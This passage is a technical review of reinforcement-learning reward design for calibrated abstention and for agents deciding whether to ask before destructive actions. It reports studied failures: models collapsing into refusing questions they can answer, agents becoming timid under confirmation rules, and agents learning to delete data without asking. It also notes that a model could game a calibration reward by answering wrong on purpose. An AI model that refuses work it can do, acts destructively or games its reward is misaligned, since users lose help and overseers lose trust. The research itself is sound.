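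Suppose that a group contains only two distinct rewards, and that a share ρ of the rollouts earns the higher one, *r*<sub>H</sub>, while the rest earn *r*<sub>L</sub>. The mean and standard deviation are

$$\bar R = \rho\, r_H + (1-\rho)\, r_L, \qquad \sigma = (r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

The higher reward lies (1 − ρ)(*r*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>L</sub>) above the mean and the lower one lies ρ(*r*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>L</sub>) below it. Dividing by σ cancels the gap between them:

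$$A_H = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_L = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

The advantages depend on how many rollouts earned each reward, not on how far apart the rewards are. In the earlier group of six successes and two failures, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether a failure loses one point or a million.

When a group contains three distinct rewards, the advantages still partly reflect the size of the penalty. In a hypothetical group with four correct answers worth 1, two abstentions worth 0 and two wrong answers, abstaining has an advantage of −0.30 if a wrong answer loses 1 point, so training discourages it. The advantage rises to +0.42 if a wrong answer loses 9 points, and to +0.56 if it loses 99.

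But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. Groups in which every response earned the same reward, which provide no signal, eventually dominated, and most of the others had only two different rewards. They say this is why Wu and colleagues' model did not follow its stated thresholds. Sampling 16 responses per question instead of eight roughly doubled the computation needed to generate them, but the abstention rates for different thresholds still largely overlapped.

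### Asking and acting in a group of eight

In a hypothetical example, an agent is about to delete a volume worth $100,000. It has a 1% chance of being wrong, and asking the user first costs $2. In a group of eight rollouts, four ask first and four delete the volume without asking. The user catches every error when asked. All eight rollouts earn the same reward for the task, so their total rewards differ only by the cost of asking and any damage.

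In about 96% (0.99<sup>4</sup>) of such groups, none of the four acting rollouts makes an error, and asking only wastes $2. In nearly all the others, exactly one rollout destroys the data.

| Method | Group | Asked | Acted without harm | Acted and caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | No error | −1 | +1 | none |
| Group normalisation | One error | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Mean-centring | No error | −1 | +1 | none |
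| Mean-centring | One error | +12,499 | +12,501 | −87,499 |

With group normalisation, the average advantage over many groups is about +0.95 for acting and −0.95 for asking, so training makes the agent less likely to ask. A volume worth $10 million gives the same result. The size of the asking cost disappears too, so a one-cent fee is enough to reverse the direction of training. If questions were free, groups without an error would provide no signal, and the rare groups with an error would favour asking. If a question cost one cent, asking would still get −1 in every group without an error, and these groups would outweigh the rare ones.

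Under the rule *eM* > *c*, the agent should ask whenever its error probability is above 0.002%. With group normalisation and an even split between asking and acting, training favours asking only when the error probability is above about 25%, for any loss much larger than the asking cost. With other splits, the threshold lies between roughly 22% and 50%.

If the danger depends on a hidden fact that is the same for the whole group, such as whether the volume also serves production, the agent learns to ask only when harm is more than 50% likely. Either all the rollouts that act cause damage or none do, and the advantages are equally large in both cases. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that larger penalties had only a small effect on their tool-using agents.

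*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that the same division inflates small rewards in language-model agents. The agents could earn a small bonus for predicting what the environment would return next. In groups where every rollout failed the task, the division cancelled the bonus's small coefficient and turned the remaining differences into advantages of 5 to 9, positive or negative.

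Mean-centring on its own preserves the sizes of penalties. If *k* of the four acting rollouts cause damage, the average advantage of acting exceeds that of asking by *c* − *kM*/4, which averages *c* − *eM* over many groups. This average is −$998 for the volume, so training favours asking, and +$1.50 for a folder worth $50, so training favours acting. The sign is right at every level of stakes, but only on average. In 96% of groups the update pushes slightly towards acting, and the whole correction comes from the other 4%.

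### When the largest penalties take over

Preserving penalty sizes can cause the opposite problem. In the group with one error, the harmful rollout has an advantage about 87,000 times as large as any in a group without an error. All these updates change the same weights, so a few groups with very large penalties can outweigh the rest. He and colleagues call this gradient dominance. The number of such groups also varies from batch to batch, which makes the size of the updates fluctuate sharply and can make training unstable.

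Random stakes make the imbalance easy to calculate. With a log-uniform draw between $1 and $1,000,000, the probability density is proportional to 1/*M*. If the penalty is linear and the error probability constant, the share of the expected penalty that comes from stakes between *a* and *b* is

$$\frac{\int_a^b M \cdot \frac{1}{M}\, dM}{\int_1^{10^6} M \cdot \frac{1}{M}\, dM} = \frac{b-a}{999{,}999}.$$

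Tasks worth $100,000 or more account for 90% of the expected penalty, though they are only a sixth of the total, while the half of tasks worth less than $1,000 account for 0.1%. The tasks worth $100,000 or more also produce 99% of the noise in the updates, because the noise depends on the squares of the penalties. An agent trained on these tasks may learn to ask before large deletions long before it learns not to ask about a $15 refund.

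*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested several penalty weights on a control problem without language models. A weight of 100 was too weak to teach the system its constraint, while a weight of 1,000 made the gradients so variable that training became unstable. A weight of 350 worked best, though each weight had only one run.

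*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that a single learning rate would suit games with very different scoring. The paper acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and a pellet earns 25, but both rewards become 1. Using this method for damage would give a duplicate email and a wiped database the same penalty.

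van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, measured what happens without clipping. Across 57 games, typical gradient sizes varied by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single step size suited them all. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread of the values that the network has to predict, and trains the network on normalised values. When the estimate changes, the program adjusts the last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. This narrowed the range of gradient sizes to less than two orders of magnitude, and the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts. It scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games and worse on the others.

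Another experiment tested rare large values. A small network had to learn numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a step size small enough that the large examples didn't disrupt learning, so it learned the smaller numbers slowly. Pop-Art could use a step size ten times as large.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), one agent learned all 57 Atari games from unclipped rewards and reached a median of 101% of human performance, while a baseline without Pop-Art stayed near zero. Later Atari agents mostly compressed the predicted values instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). When outcomes depend on chance, compression can cause the same distortion as a logarithmic damage penalty.

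Pop-Art also divides by a measure of spread, but it calculates that measure from a long history of play. It therefore divides the values of a ghost and a pellet in the same game by nearly the same number, so the ghost keeps its value relative to the pellet. Group normalisation calculates a new standard deviation from each set of eight rollouts, and that number jumps in the group where the loss occurs.

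In the example of the volume, the standard deviation over many groups is about $7,050. If the program divided every group's mean-centred rewards by that fixed number, acting would average 0.14 less than asking, so training would favour asking. The difference would still be 0.14 for a volume worth $1 million, so the larger loss would not dominate. The standard deviation is hard to estimate, however, because only one rollout in 200 causes a loss, and until the first loss the estimate would be far too low.

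### Shrinking the reward without moving the threshold

RLEC, the method that He and colleagues propose, drops the division by the standard deviation and limits the large penalties in the reward itself. The prompt states a target *p*, which works like Kalai and colleagues' confidence level *t*. RLEC multiplies their three rewards by (1 − *p*)<sup>*b*</sup>:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-p)^b & \text{correct} \\ -p\,(1-p)^{b-1} & \text{wrong} \\ 0 & \text{abstained} \end{cases}$$

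An answer that is correct with probability *q* then has an expected reward of (1 − *p*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>(*q* − *p*). This is positive exactly when *q* > *p*, so *b* changes the size of the rewards but not the best decision.

| Target *p* | Correct / wrong at *b* = 0 | At *b* = 0.5 | At *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 / −0.11 | +0.95 / −0.11 | +0.90 / −0.10 |
| 0.5 | +1 / −1 | +0.71 / −0.71 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
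| 0.9 | +1 / −9 | +0.32 / −2.85 | +0.10 / −0.90 |

At *b* = 1 no penalty exceeds 1, but the gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer is also 1 at every target. Mean-centring then cancels the target in any group with no abstentions. Terven and colleagues, whose reward is the *b* = 1 version, noted this. RLEC therefore raises *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the contrast between targets is strong at the start, when the model has to learn to tell them apart, and the updates become more stable later.

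In experiments on question answering without tools, He and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions come with paragraphs of evidence, but sometimes one or both of the relevant paragraphs are missing. Training ran for five passes through the data, with eight responses per question and no KL anchor. The models were tested on eight benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 for mathematics; HotpotQA, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified for factual knowledge; and MMLU-Pro and GPQA for science.

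As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target had little effect on three comparison models: one trained only to be correct, one trained with a fixed penalty of 1, and one trained with Wu and colleagues' method. When the models had to answer everything, RLEC training made little difference to accuracy. The smaller model got 57.4% right with RLEC and 58.2% when trained only to be correct, and the larger model got 64.1% and 64.0%.

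On AIME problems, the abstention rate also rose steadily as the target increased in steps of 0.01, up to a target of 0.95, which was higher than any used in training. The share of wrong answers fell much faster than the share of correct ones. In another test, allowing longer responses raised the larger model's AIME score from 27% to 39%. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the model with the longer limit abstained less at high targets, as a more capable model should.

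An accuracy of 81% is still short of the 90% target, and the shortfall was far worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions of which the smaller model could answer about 5%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was on average 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 points for the model trained only to be correct. It had learned to abstain more often, but many of the answers it gave were still wrong.

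One could instead train a model to report its confidence and let a program apply the target. He et al. compared RLEC with such a method, RLCR, using the *b* = 1 reward as the score. RLCR scored 0.235 against RLEC's 0.214 with the smaller model, but 0.236 against 0.261 with the larger one. The RLCR model reported confidence only to one decimal place, so targets of 0.81 and 0.89 had the same effect.

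### Which parts of the method matter

He and colleagues also trained versions of the smaller model with one part changed. In the table, the shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over the targets from 0 to 0.9.

| Version | Abstention followed the target? | Accuracy if forced to answer | Shortfall (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* rising steadily from 0 to 1 | Yes, from mid-training | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
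| *b* rising along a sine curve | Yes | 56.6% | 2.2 | 0.204 |
| *b* fixed at 0 | Yes, early but unstable | 57.0% | 1.0 | 0.222 |
| *b* fixed at 0.5 | Yes, after about 400 steps | 57.2% | 0.8 | 0.222 |
| *b* fixed at 1 | No | 58.3% | 2.9 | 0.198 |
| Learning rate reduced over time | Yes | 56.7% | 1.1 | 0.219 |

A version that restored only the division by the standard deviation also failed to follow the target. Its abstention rates were nearly the same for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This is good evidence that the division caused the failure.

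The evidence for raising *b* gradually is weaker. The versions with *b* fixed at 0 and 0.5 had smaller shortfalls and higher scores. He and colleagues preferred the gradual increase because it kept the highest accuracy among the versions that followed the target. That advantage came mainly from AIME, where it scored 19.8% against 16.3% and 15.6%. Each version was trained only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

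Average scores also hide the failure at *b* = 1. If all eight benchmarks count equally, that version's shortfall is 10.9 points, slightly better than the 11.4 points for the gradual increase. Only the abstention rates for each target show that it abstained at about the same rate whatever target the prompt specified.

To adapt RLEC to an agent, a developer could divide every reward in an episode by *M*<sup>*b*</sup>, which leaves the rule *eM* > *c* unchanged. With mean-centring, the average advantage of acting over asking would be (*c* − *eM*)/*M*<sup>*b*</sup>. The table shows this advantage for a hypothetical agent with a 1% error probability and a $2 asking cost.

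| Damage if wrong | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | +1.90 | +0.60 | +0.19 |
| $100 | +1.00 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| $1,000 | −8.00 | −0.25 | −0.008 |
| $10,000 | −98 | −0.98 | −0.010 |
| $1,000,000 | −9,998 | −10 | −0.010 |

The largest losses dominate at *b* = 0, while tasks with small losses dominate at *b* = 1, where an agent that had learned to ask about large deletions might gradually forget to do so. At *b* = 0.5 the signals are much closer in size, and the top tenfold range of losses supplies 68% of the expected penalty, compared with 90% at *b* = 0. An agent might therefore do better if *b* stopped rising at around 0.5, but nobody seems to have tried this with agents that use tools and tasks that differ in how much damage a mistake really does.

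### The dispute over the standard deviation

Researchers had dropped the division for other reasons before anyone tried to train models to follow stated targets. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed it from their variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, because it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. When nearly all responses to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the update.

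Reinforcement learning programs more often calculate the standard deviation over a whole batch. This would preserve the difference between a $10 mistake and a $100,000 one in the same batch, but a huge loss would also shrink every other update in its batch.

Bereket and Leskovec found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) that the division makes models overconfident when outcomes depend on chance. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect in a laboratory experiment, and rewarded it according to the probability it had given to the actual result. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Its yes-or-no predictions were about equally accurate, at 67% with the division and 68% without it.

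The cause is much the same as in the volume example. Suppose the model is fairly sure of a result. If the opposite happens, the rewards in the group are far apart, so the division shrinks the update. If the expected result happens, the rewards are close together, so the division enlarges it. The model therefore learns too little from surprises, just as the agent in that example learns too little from its rare disasters.

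Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, confirmed the problem in an agent with tools. Their agent, based on the model GLM-4.5-Air, searches news articles, reads them, runs calculations and then gives probabilities for the possible outcomes of an event. They show that, for large groups, the division trains the agent towards the wrong probabilities. Instead of the true probability *q*(*k*) of outcome *k*, the update aims at a value proportional to

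$$\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k + \epsilon},$$

where σ<sub>k</sub> is the spread of the rewards when *k* happens and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Outcomes that spread the rewards widely get too little weight.

In one pair of training runs, the agent's Brier score, which measures forecasting error, was 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it. The second score is slightly worse than the 0.771 that comes from giving every outcome the same probability. The agent's most likely outcome was correct about equally often in both runs, so a test of accuracy alone would not have shown the damage. But an agent needs the probabilities themselves to compare *eM* with the reward it loses by asking a question.

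Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They prove that, for questions with right-or-wrong rewards, the variance of the rewards limits the curvature of the training objective. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps where the objective is flat and smaller ones where it curves sharply. This makes training converge faster under their assumptions, one of which is that updates for different questions don't interfere. On two sets of mathematics problems, the division improved a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they could not distinguish the results with the division from those without it.

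The argument does not apply to damage penalties, because the proof assumes rewards of 0 and 1. With those rewards, the standard deviation depends only on how often the model succeeds, so dividing by it removes no information about the size of a penalty. A $100,000 penalty makes the standard deviation large, so dividing by it makes the training steps smallest, relative to the damage, when the most is at stake.

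Ge and colleagues also propose selecting questions in proportion to their standard deviation, which keeps the average update in line with the original objective. An agent would then see high-stakes tasks more often instead of getting a larger update from each one. But if stakes ranged from $1 to $1 million, it would hardly ever see a low-stakes task.

Removing the division seems to do little harm. When He and colleagues trained the smaller model only for correctness, it got 58.5% of questions right with the division and 58.2% without. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference in short runs with a model of 1 billion parameters. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), the division generally made the final results on an arithmetic game worse.

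*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) suggests a reason for these mixed results. The division does no harm and may help when rewards are reliable, but it magnifies the noise when rewards are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, proves that the noise in the update grows as the variance of a task's rewards falls. The variance is low in a group where no attempt contains an error, because the rewards differ only by the penalty for asking a question.

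### Normalising each part of the reward separately

A reward for caution has at least three parts: task success, damage and the asking cost. Mean-centring keeps their sizes, but the model can then fail to learn from a small part next to a large one. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for the right format was 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, the model used the right format 76.3% of the time. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it never did, although its calls were almost as accurate. The difference in scale between the two rewards probably contributed, and the difference between a $2 asking cost and a $100,000 penalty is proportionally far larger.

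The GDPO method normalises each part of the reward within the group, adds the results and then normalises the sum over the whole batch. With GDPO, the format was right 80.7% of the time, and accuracy rose from 30.2% with ordinary GRPO to 32.8%.

Separate normalisation protects the asking cost but still removes the size of the damage. In a group with one loss, the damage part for the harmful rollout is −2.65 whether the loss is $1,000 or $1 million. The developer has to restore the size afterwards, for example by multiplying the normalised damage by *M* and the normalised asking cost by *c*. In a group of eight with rare errors, training would then favour asking once *eM* exceeded a threshold between 0.66*c* and *c*, depending on how many rollouts asked. This is close to the right rule, but the largest losses would dominate the gradient again, so the developer would still need to shrink the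 rewards in high-stakes episodes.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies separate normalisation to limits on rule-breaking instead of fixed penalties. The developer chooses how often the agent may break a rule, and the program raises the penalty weight while the agent exceeds that limit. If the program adds the reward and penalties before normalising, changing one weight also changes the standard deviation, and with it the influence of every other part. Normalising each part first made training more stable in a simple grid world with lava and a battery. The agents also kept to their limits better there, in simulated driving and in mathematics. The method does not exactly preserve the original objective, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. It also records only whether the agent broke a rule, so a developer would need separate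 limits for small and large losses.

*TIAR* (2026) describes a similar side effect in question answering. Changing only the reward for abstention shifted the group's mean and standard deviation, which also changed the advantages of correct and wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points, while the measure of abstention improved by only 0.15.

Even with separate normalisation, a weight may not have the effect a developer expects. In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues also trained a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, apparently because the limit was much easier to learn than the mathematics. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and the weights then had a more predictable effect. For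 an agent, the equivalent would be a bonus of *c* for not asking, given only if the rollout did no damage. Asking would then be better when *eM* > (1 − *e*)*c*, which is almost the original rule when errors are rare.

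## Why error penalties can make an agent stop acting

A model can learn to stop answering even if the penalty is the right size and the training algorithm preserves that size. Che and colleagues demonstrated this for question answering in August 2026, using the usual rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong answer and 0 for withholding an answer. To maximize expected reward, a model should answer whenever its chance of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5, the penalty in their main experiments. But their models stopped answering almost all questions, including ones they could get right about 95% of the time.

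### How the gate closes

In the mathematical analysis, the model first chooses between answering and abstaining, and produces the content only if it answers. Che and colleagues call the first choice a gate. Its setting is a number *z*, and the model answers with probability

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At *z* = 2 the model answers 88% of the time, and at *z* = −5 only 0.7%.

If an answer is correct with probability *q*, its expected score is *m* = *q* − λ(1 − *q*). Abstaining scores zero, so the expected score of the whole choice is *am*. Training moves *z* in the direction that raises this score, while the KL anchor pulls it back towards its starting value *z*<sub>0</sub>. The two forces add up to

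$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(z - z_0)\,\big],$$

where β is the weight of the anchor in the training objective.

The anchor's term β(*z* − *z*<sub>0</sub>) grows as the model drifts, but it is multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), which goes to zero as the gate closes. Suppose that β is 0.01 and the starting model answers 88% of the time. When the answer rate has fallen to 50%, the anchor's pull is 0.005. When the rate has fallen to 0.01%, the gate is more than five times as far from its starting value, but the pull is only about 0.00001. The pull from the reward for answering questions the model knows well shrinks by the same factor, so neither force reopens the gate.

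For the same starting model, the anchor's penalty for never answering is also small, at β ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question. Swapping the two models in the KL divergence would give an anchor that keeps pulling the agent back toward answering as its probability of answering nears zero, but standard training does not use that version. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varied output, fades in the same way as the usual anchor.

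In this analysis the collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share the internal signal that sets the gate, and that signal has a limited range.
- Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

The second condition explains why the model abstains on questions it knows. If each question had its own gate, the gates for easy questions would open and those for hard ones would close. Suppose instead that all questions share one gate and λ is 4.5. The model has a 25% chance of answering correctly on the hard questions, which make up 80% of the total, and a 95% chance on the easy ones. Answering a hard question loses 3.13 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.73. Because the hard questions are more common and lose more per answer, training closes the shared gate, and the model abstains on the easy questions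 too.

Meanwhile the average reward improves. In this example it is −2.36 if the model answers every question, −0.24 if it answers a random tenth of them, and almost zero if it answers none. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the training time. A developer who watches only the reward curve sees steady progress towards zero, although a model that answered only the easy questions would earn +0.15. The developer could spot the problem immediately by tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

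### When every penalty acts as a penalty of one

Group normalisation adds a second distortion once answers are rare. If the model answers less than one time in eight, a group of eight responses usually contains at most one answer. A lone answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 100. Its average advantage is 2.65(2*q* − 1), which is positive whenever *q* is above 50%.

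Every penalty the designer sets therefore has the same effect as a penalty of one. At λ = 4.5, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected score of −0.65, yet training makes the model more likely to answer. When answers are more common, training makes the model less likely to answer the same question, so its answer rate on that question settles at around one in eight. The group size then determines how often the model answers, regardless of the penalty.

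Some training programs discard groups of rollouts in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that this does not prevent the collapse, because the expected push per rollout stays the same.

### The collapse in two language models

Che and colleagues did not use group normalisation in their main experiments, so it cannot explain the results. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on short factual questions. On 80% of the training questions, the model was right only 15 to 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. It had to start each response with one of two tokens, one that began an answer and one that refused and ended the response, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering.

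They then measured that probability on 500 new questions the model knew well. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the difficult training questions but kept everything else, including the KL anchor on those questions.

| Run | Median at start | At step 10 | At step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, penalty rule (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | below 0.00002 |
| 1.5B, control (three runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
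| 7B, penalty rule (one run) | 0.555 | collapsed | 1.0 |
| 7B, control (one run) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

When the researchers forced the smaller model to answer, it was right 94 to 97% of the time throughout, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly. The control shows that the difficult questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the anchor gradient was below 0.000000001. In a control run, the reward gradient was 108.

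The larger model's answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The theory allows for this recovery, because the few remaining answers slowly strengthen the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones. The median answer probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer correctly.

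Both models belong to one family, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. An agent usually decides whether to ask in the middle of a task and in free text, without a special first token, and nobody has shown that the same collapse happens in that setting. The control establishes the mechanism in a full language model, but the experiments do not show how common the collapse is in ordinary training.

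### Training the confidence and applying the threshold later

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *p*, and a program abstains on its behalf only when people use the model. With *v* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha v + 1 - (v-p)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score. Because every response contains an answer, the model cannot avoid this penalty by abstaining, and an inaccurate confidence estimate always produces a training signal.

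The reward for correctness, α, has to be large enough that a model doesn't gain by giving wrong answers on purpose. Without that reward, a model with accurate confidence earns 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is 0.79 for a question it gets right 30% of the time and 1 for a question it always gets wrong. It could raise its score by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the two scores are 1.39 and 1, so the model scores higher by trying to be right. Che and colleagues recommend any α above 1.

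In three runs with the 1.5B model and α = 2, the share of questions that passed the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single 7B run ended with 98% of questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy. In these runs a small linear layer read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they do not show that the repair works when the model writes its confidence as text.

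### Why averaging over thresholds gives the Brier score

The reward that Wu and colleagues averaged over all thresholds is of the same kind. In the rescaled form of Kalai and colleagues' score, an answer earns *v* − *t* and abstaining earns 0. If a program lets the model answer whenever the threshold *t* is at most *p*, the average over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is

$$\int_0^p (v-t)\,dt = vp - \frac{p^2}{2}.$$

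Doubling this gives 2*vp* − *p*². Since *v* is either 0 or 1, *v*² equals *v*, and the expression can also be written as

$$v - (v-p)^2,$$

which is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score.

RLCR, the method introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), uses this reward. A model with accurate confidence gets an average reward of *q*², so being right more often always increases its reward. But the increase is tiny when *q* is near zero, so Che and colleagues give correctness a weight above 1.

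The choice of score can affect whether a model keeps trying to answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compares RLCR, which uses the Brier score, to a version that uses a logarithmic score, on a toy task where the model has to predict the next item and is often wrong. The Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy. The logarithmic version's accuracy fell to zero because it learned to abstain, in effect, by giving an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Under the logarithmic version, a model with a 30% chance of being correct earns about −0.31 on average if it tries to answer and reports that confidence honestly, and 0 if it deliberately gives an invalid answer with zero confidence.

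In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards avoid this. They show that a developer can weight the thresholds unequally without the resulting average ever making a deliberate error advantageous. If *w*(*t*) is the weight on threshold *t*, a correct answer earns the integral of *w*(*t*) from 0 to *p*, and a wrong one loses the integral of *w*(*t*)*t*/(1 − *t*) over the same range. Unequal weights are useful for agents because their thresholds depend on the damage and are far from uniform.

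### The same repair for an agent

For an agent, the threshold is *c*/*M*, the asking cost divided by the damage. The repair might work as follows:

1. Before each action that changes data, the agent prepares the action and states its error probability, *ê*.
2. During training, the program carries out the action in a copy of the environment, whatever *ê* is, and records whether it was wrong.
3. The reward depends on the outcome of the task and on how accurate *ê* was.
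4. In use, a program multiplies *ê* by the damage and asks the user if the result exceeds the asking cost.

The plain Brier score would be a poor choice for the third step. If the true error probability is 0.1% and the agent states 0.01%, the Brier score worsens by less than one millionth. But the agent would delete a $20,000 volume without asking, when it should ask about anything above $2,000.

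Averaging over damage instead of thresholds corrects this. Suppose that the damage is log-uniform between $1 and $1,000,000, and let *L* be the natural logarithm of 1,000,000. With *y* = 1 if the action was wrong and 0 otherwise, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{L}\left[\,c \,\ln\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,\hat e}{c} + y\left(\frac{c}{\hat e} - 1\right)\right].$$

The first term is the cost of the questions, and the second is the damage from errors the program did not ask about. The formula holds when *ê* is at least *c*/1,000,000 and *c* is at least $1. The expected loss is lowest when *ê* equals the true error probability. If a question costs $2, stating 0.01% when the truth is 0.1% now costs an extra $0.97 per action on average. But a single wrong action at a stated 0.01% loses about $1,448, so a few rare errors would again dominate the updates.

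This design lets the developer change the penalty for asking, or lower the damage figure after adding a backup, without retraining the agent. But the program could decide only when to ask, so the agent would have to learn separately what to ask and how to use the reply.

No published study seems to have trained an agent this way, but the forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* shows that an agent can learn to state probabilities after using tools. There is also some evidence that a model can learn a separate confidence for each step. Wu and colleagues also trained their model to mark doubtful steps in its mathematical solutions, using only the final result as feedback. Filtering by confidence improved the ratio of correct to wrong content less for single steps (0.183 on a logarithmic scale) than for whole answers (0.806). A simulated environment could grade each of an agent's actions directly, which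 should make confidence in each step easier to learn.

### Penalties beside a reward for the outcome

An agent can keep the option to abstain if something else rewards it for working. *RLVP* tests this with tool-using agents. It keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a program that checks every action against fixed rules. The program penalises forbidden actions, such as dropping a database, and credits actions that meet a requirement, such as reading a file before overwriting it. Penalties and credits apply only to the tokens of the action responsible, so the agent is penalised specifically for a reckless command even when the rollout succeeds. The method also normalises the outcome reward and the rule scores separately.

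The main test used TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands in isolated containers. The agent was based on Qwen3-4B, and each method had five training runs.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. The agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it clearly did not avoid harm by doing nothing. But it solved only about one task in ten under either method, so the test cannot show whether the penalties would hinder a capable agent. The penalty is also the same however much a forbidden command destroys.

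Penalties alone had a very different effect in a separate experiment on proving theorems with the proof checker Lean. A 30-billion-parameter model lost reward for each failed proof step and earned nothing for completing a proof. In all three runs it ended up proving almost nothing, because the surest way to avoid failed steps was not to try. When the model also received credit for progress, one run reached full success, but the other two still collapsed.

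*RLVP* proposes four design rules. Developers should penalise specific actions that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid that penalty by taking no steps. They should keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. Each penalty should come with a credit for the correct alternative. The agent has to try that alternative at least occasionally during training, and the alternative should be hard to fake.

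In one experiment, writing to a protected file silently failed unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. The agent never did this by itself, so the rewards couldn't reinforce it. After a single scripted demonstration, the trained agent succeeded on every test task. An agent that never asks for confirmation would presumably need demonstrations too, since a damage penalty can't reinforce a question the agent never asks.

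Another experiment replaced the fixed rules with the model's own judgements of its conduct. The model flagged every violation, and 94% of the cases it flagged were real violations. After training on these judgements, the agent still committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the fixed rules, and solved no tasks.

Rules about confirmation can make an agent timid. In simulated airline customer service, an agent trained with general rules such as "confirm before calling" learned within a few updates to avoid risky tool calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect. But on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone, because they specified which changes were allowed but not which one the customer wanted.

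### Mild fixed penalties

Some models have learned to abstain under a simple penalty without abstaining from every question. TruthRL, a 2025 method for question answering, uses GRPO with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. According to *TIAR*, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 19.1%. Its threshold for answering is fixed at a 50% chance of being correct.

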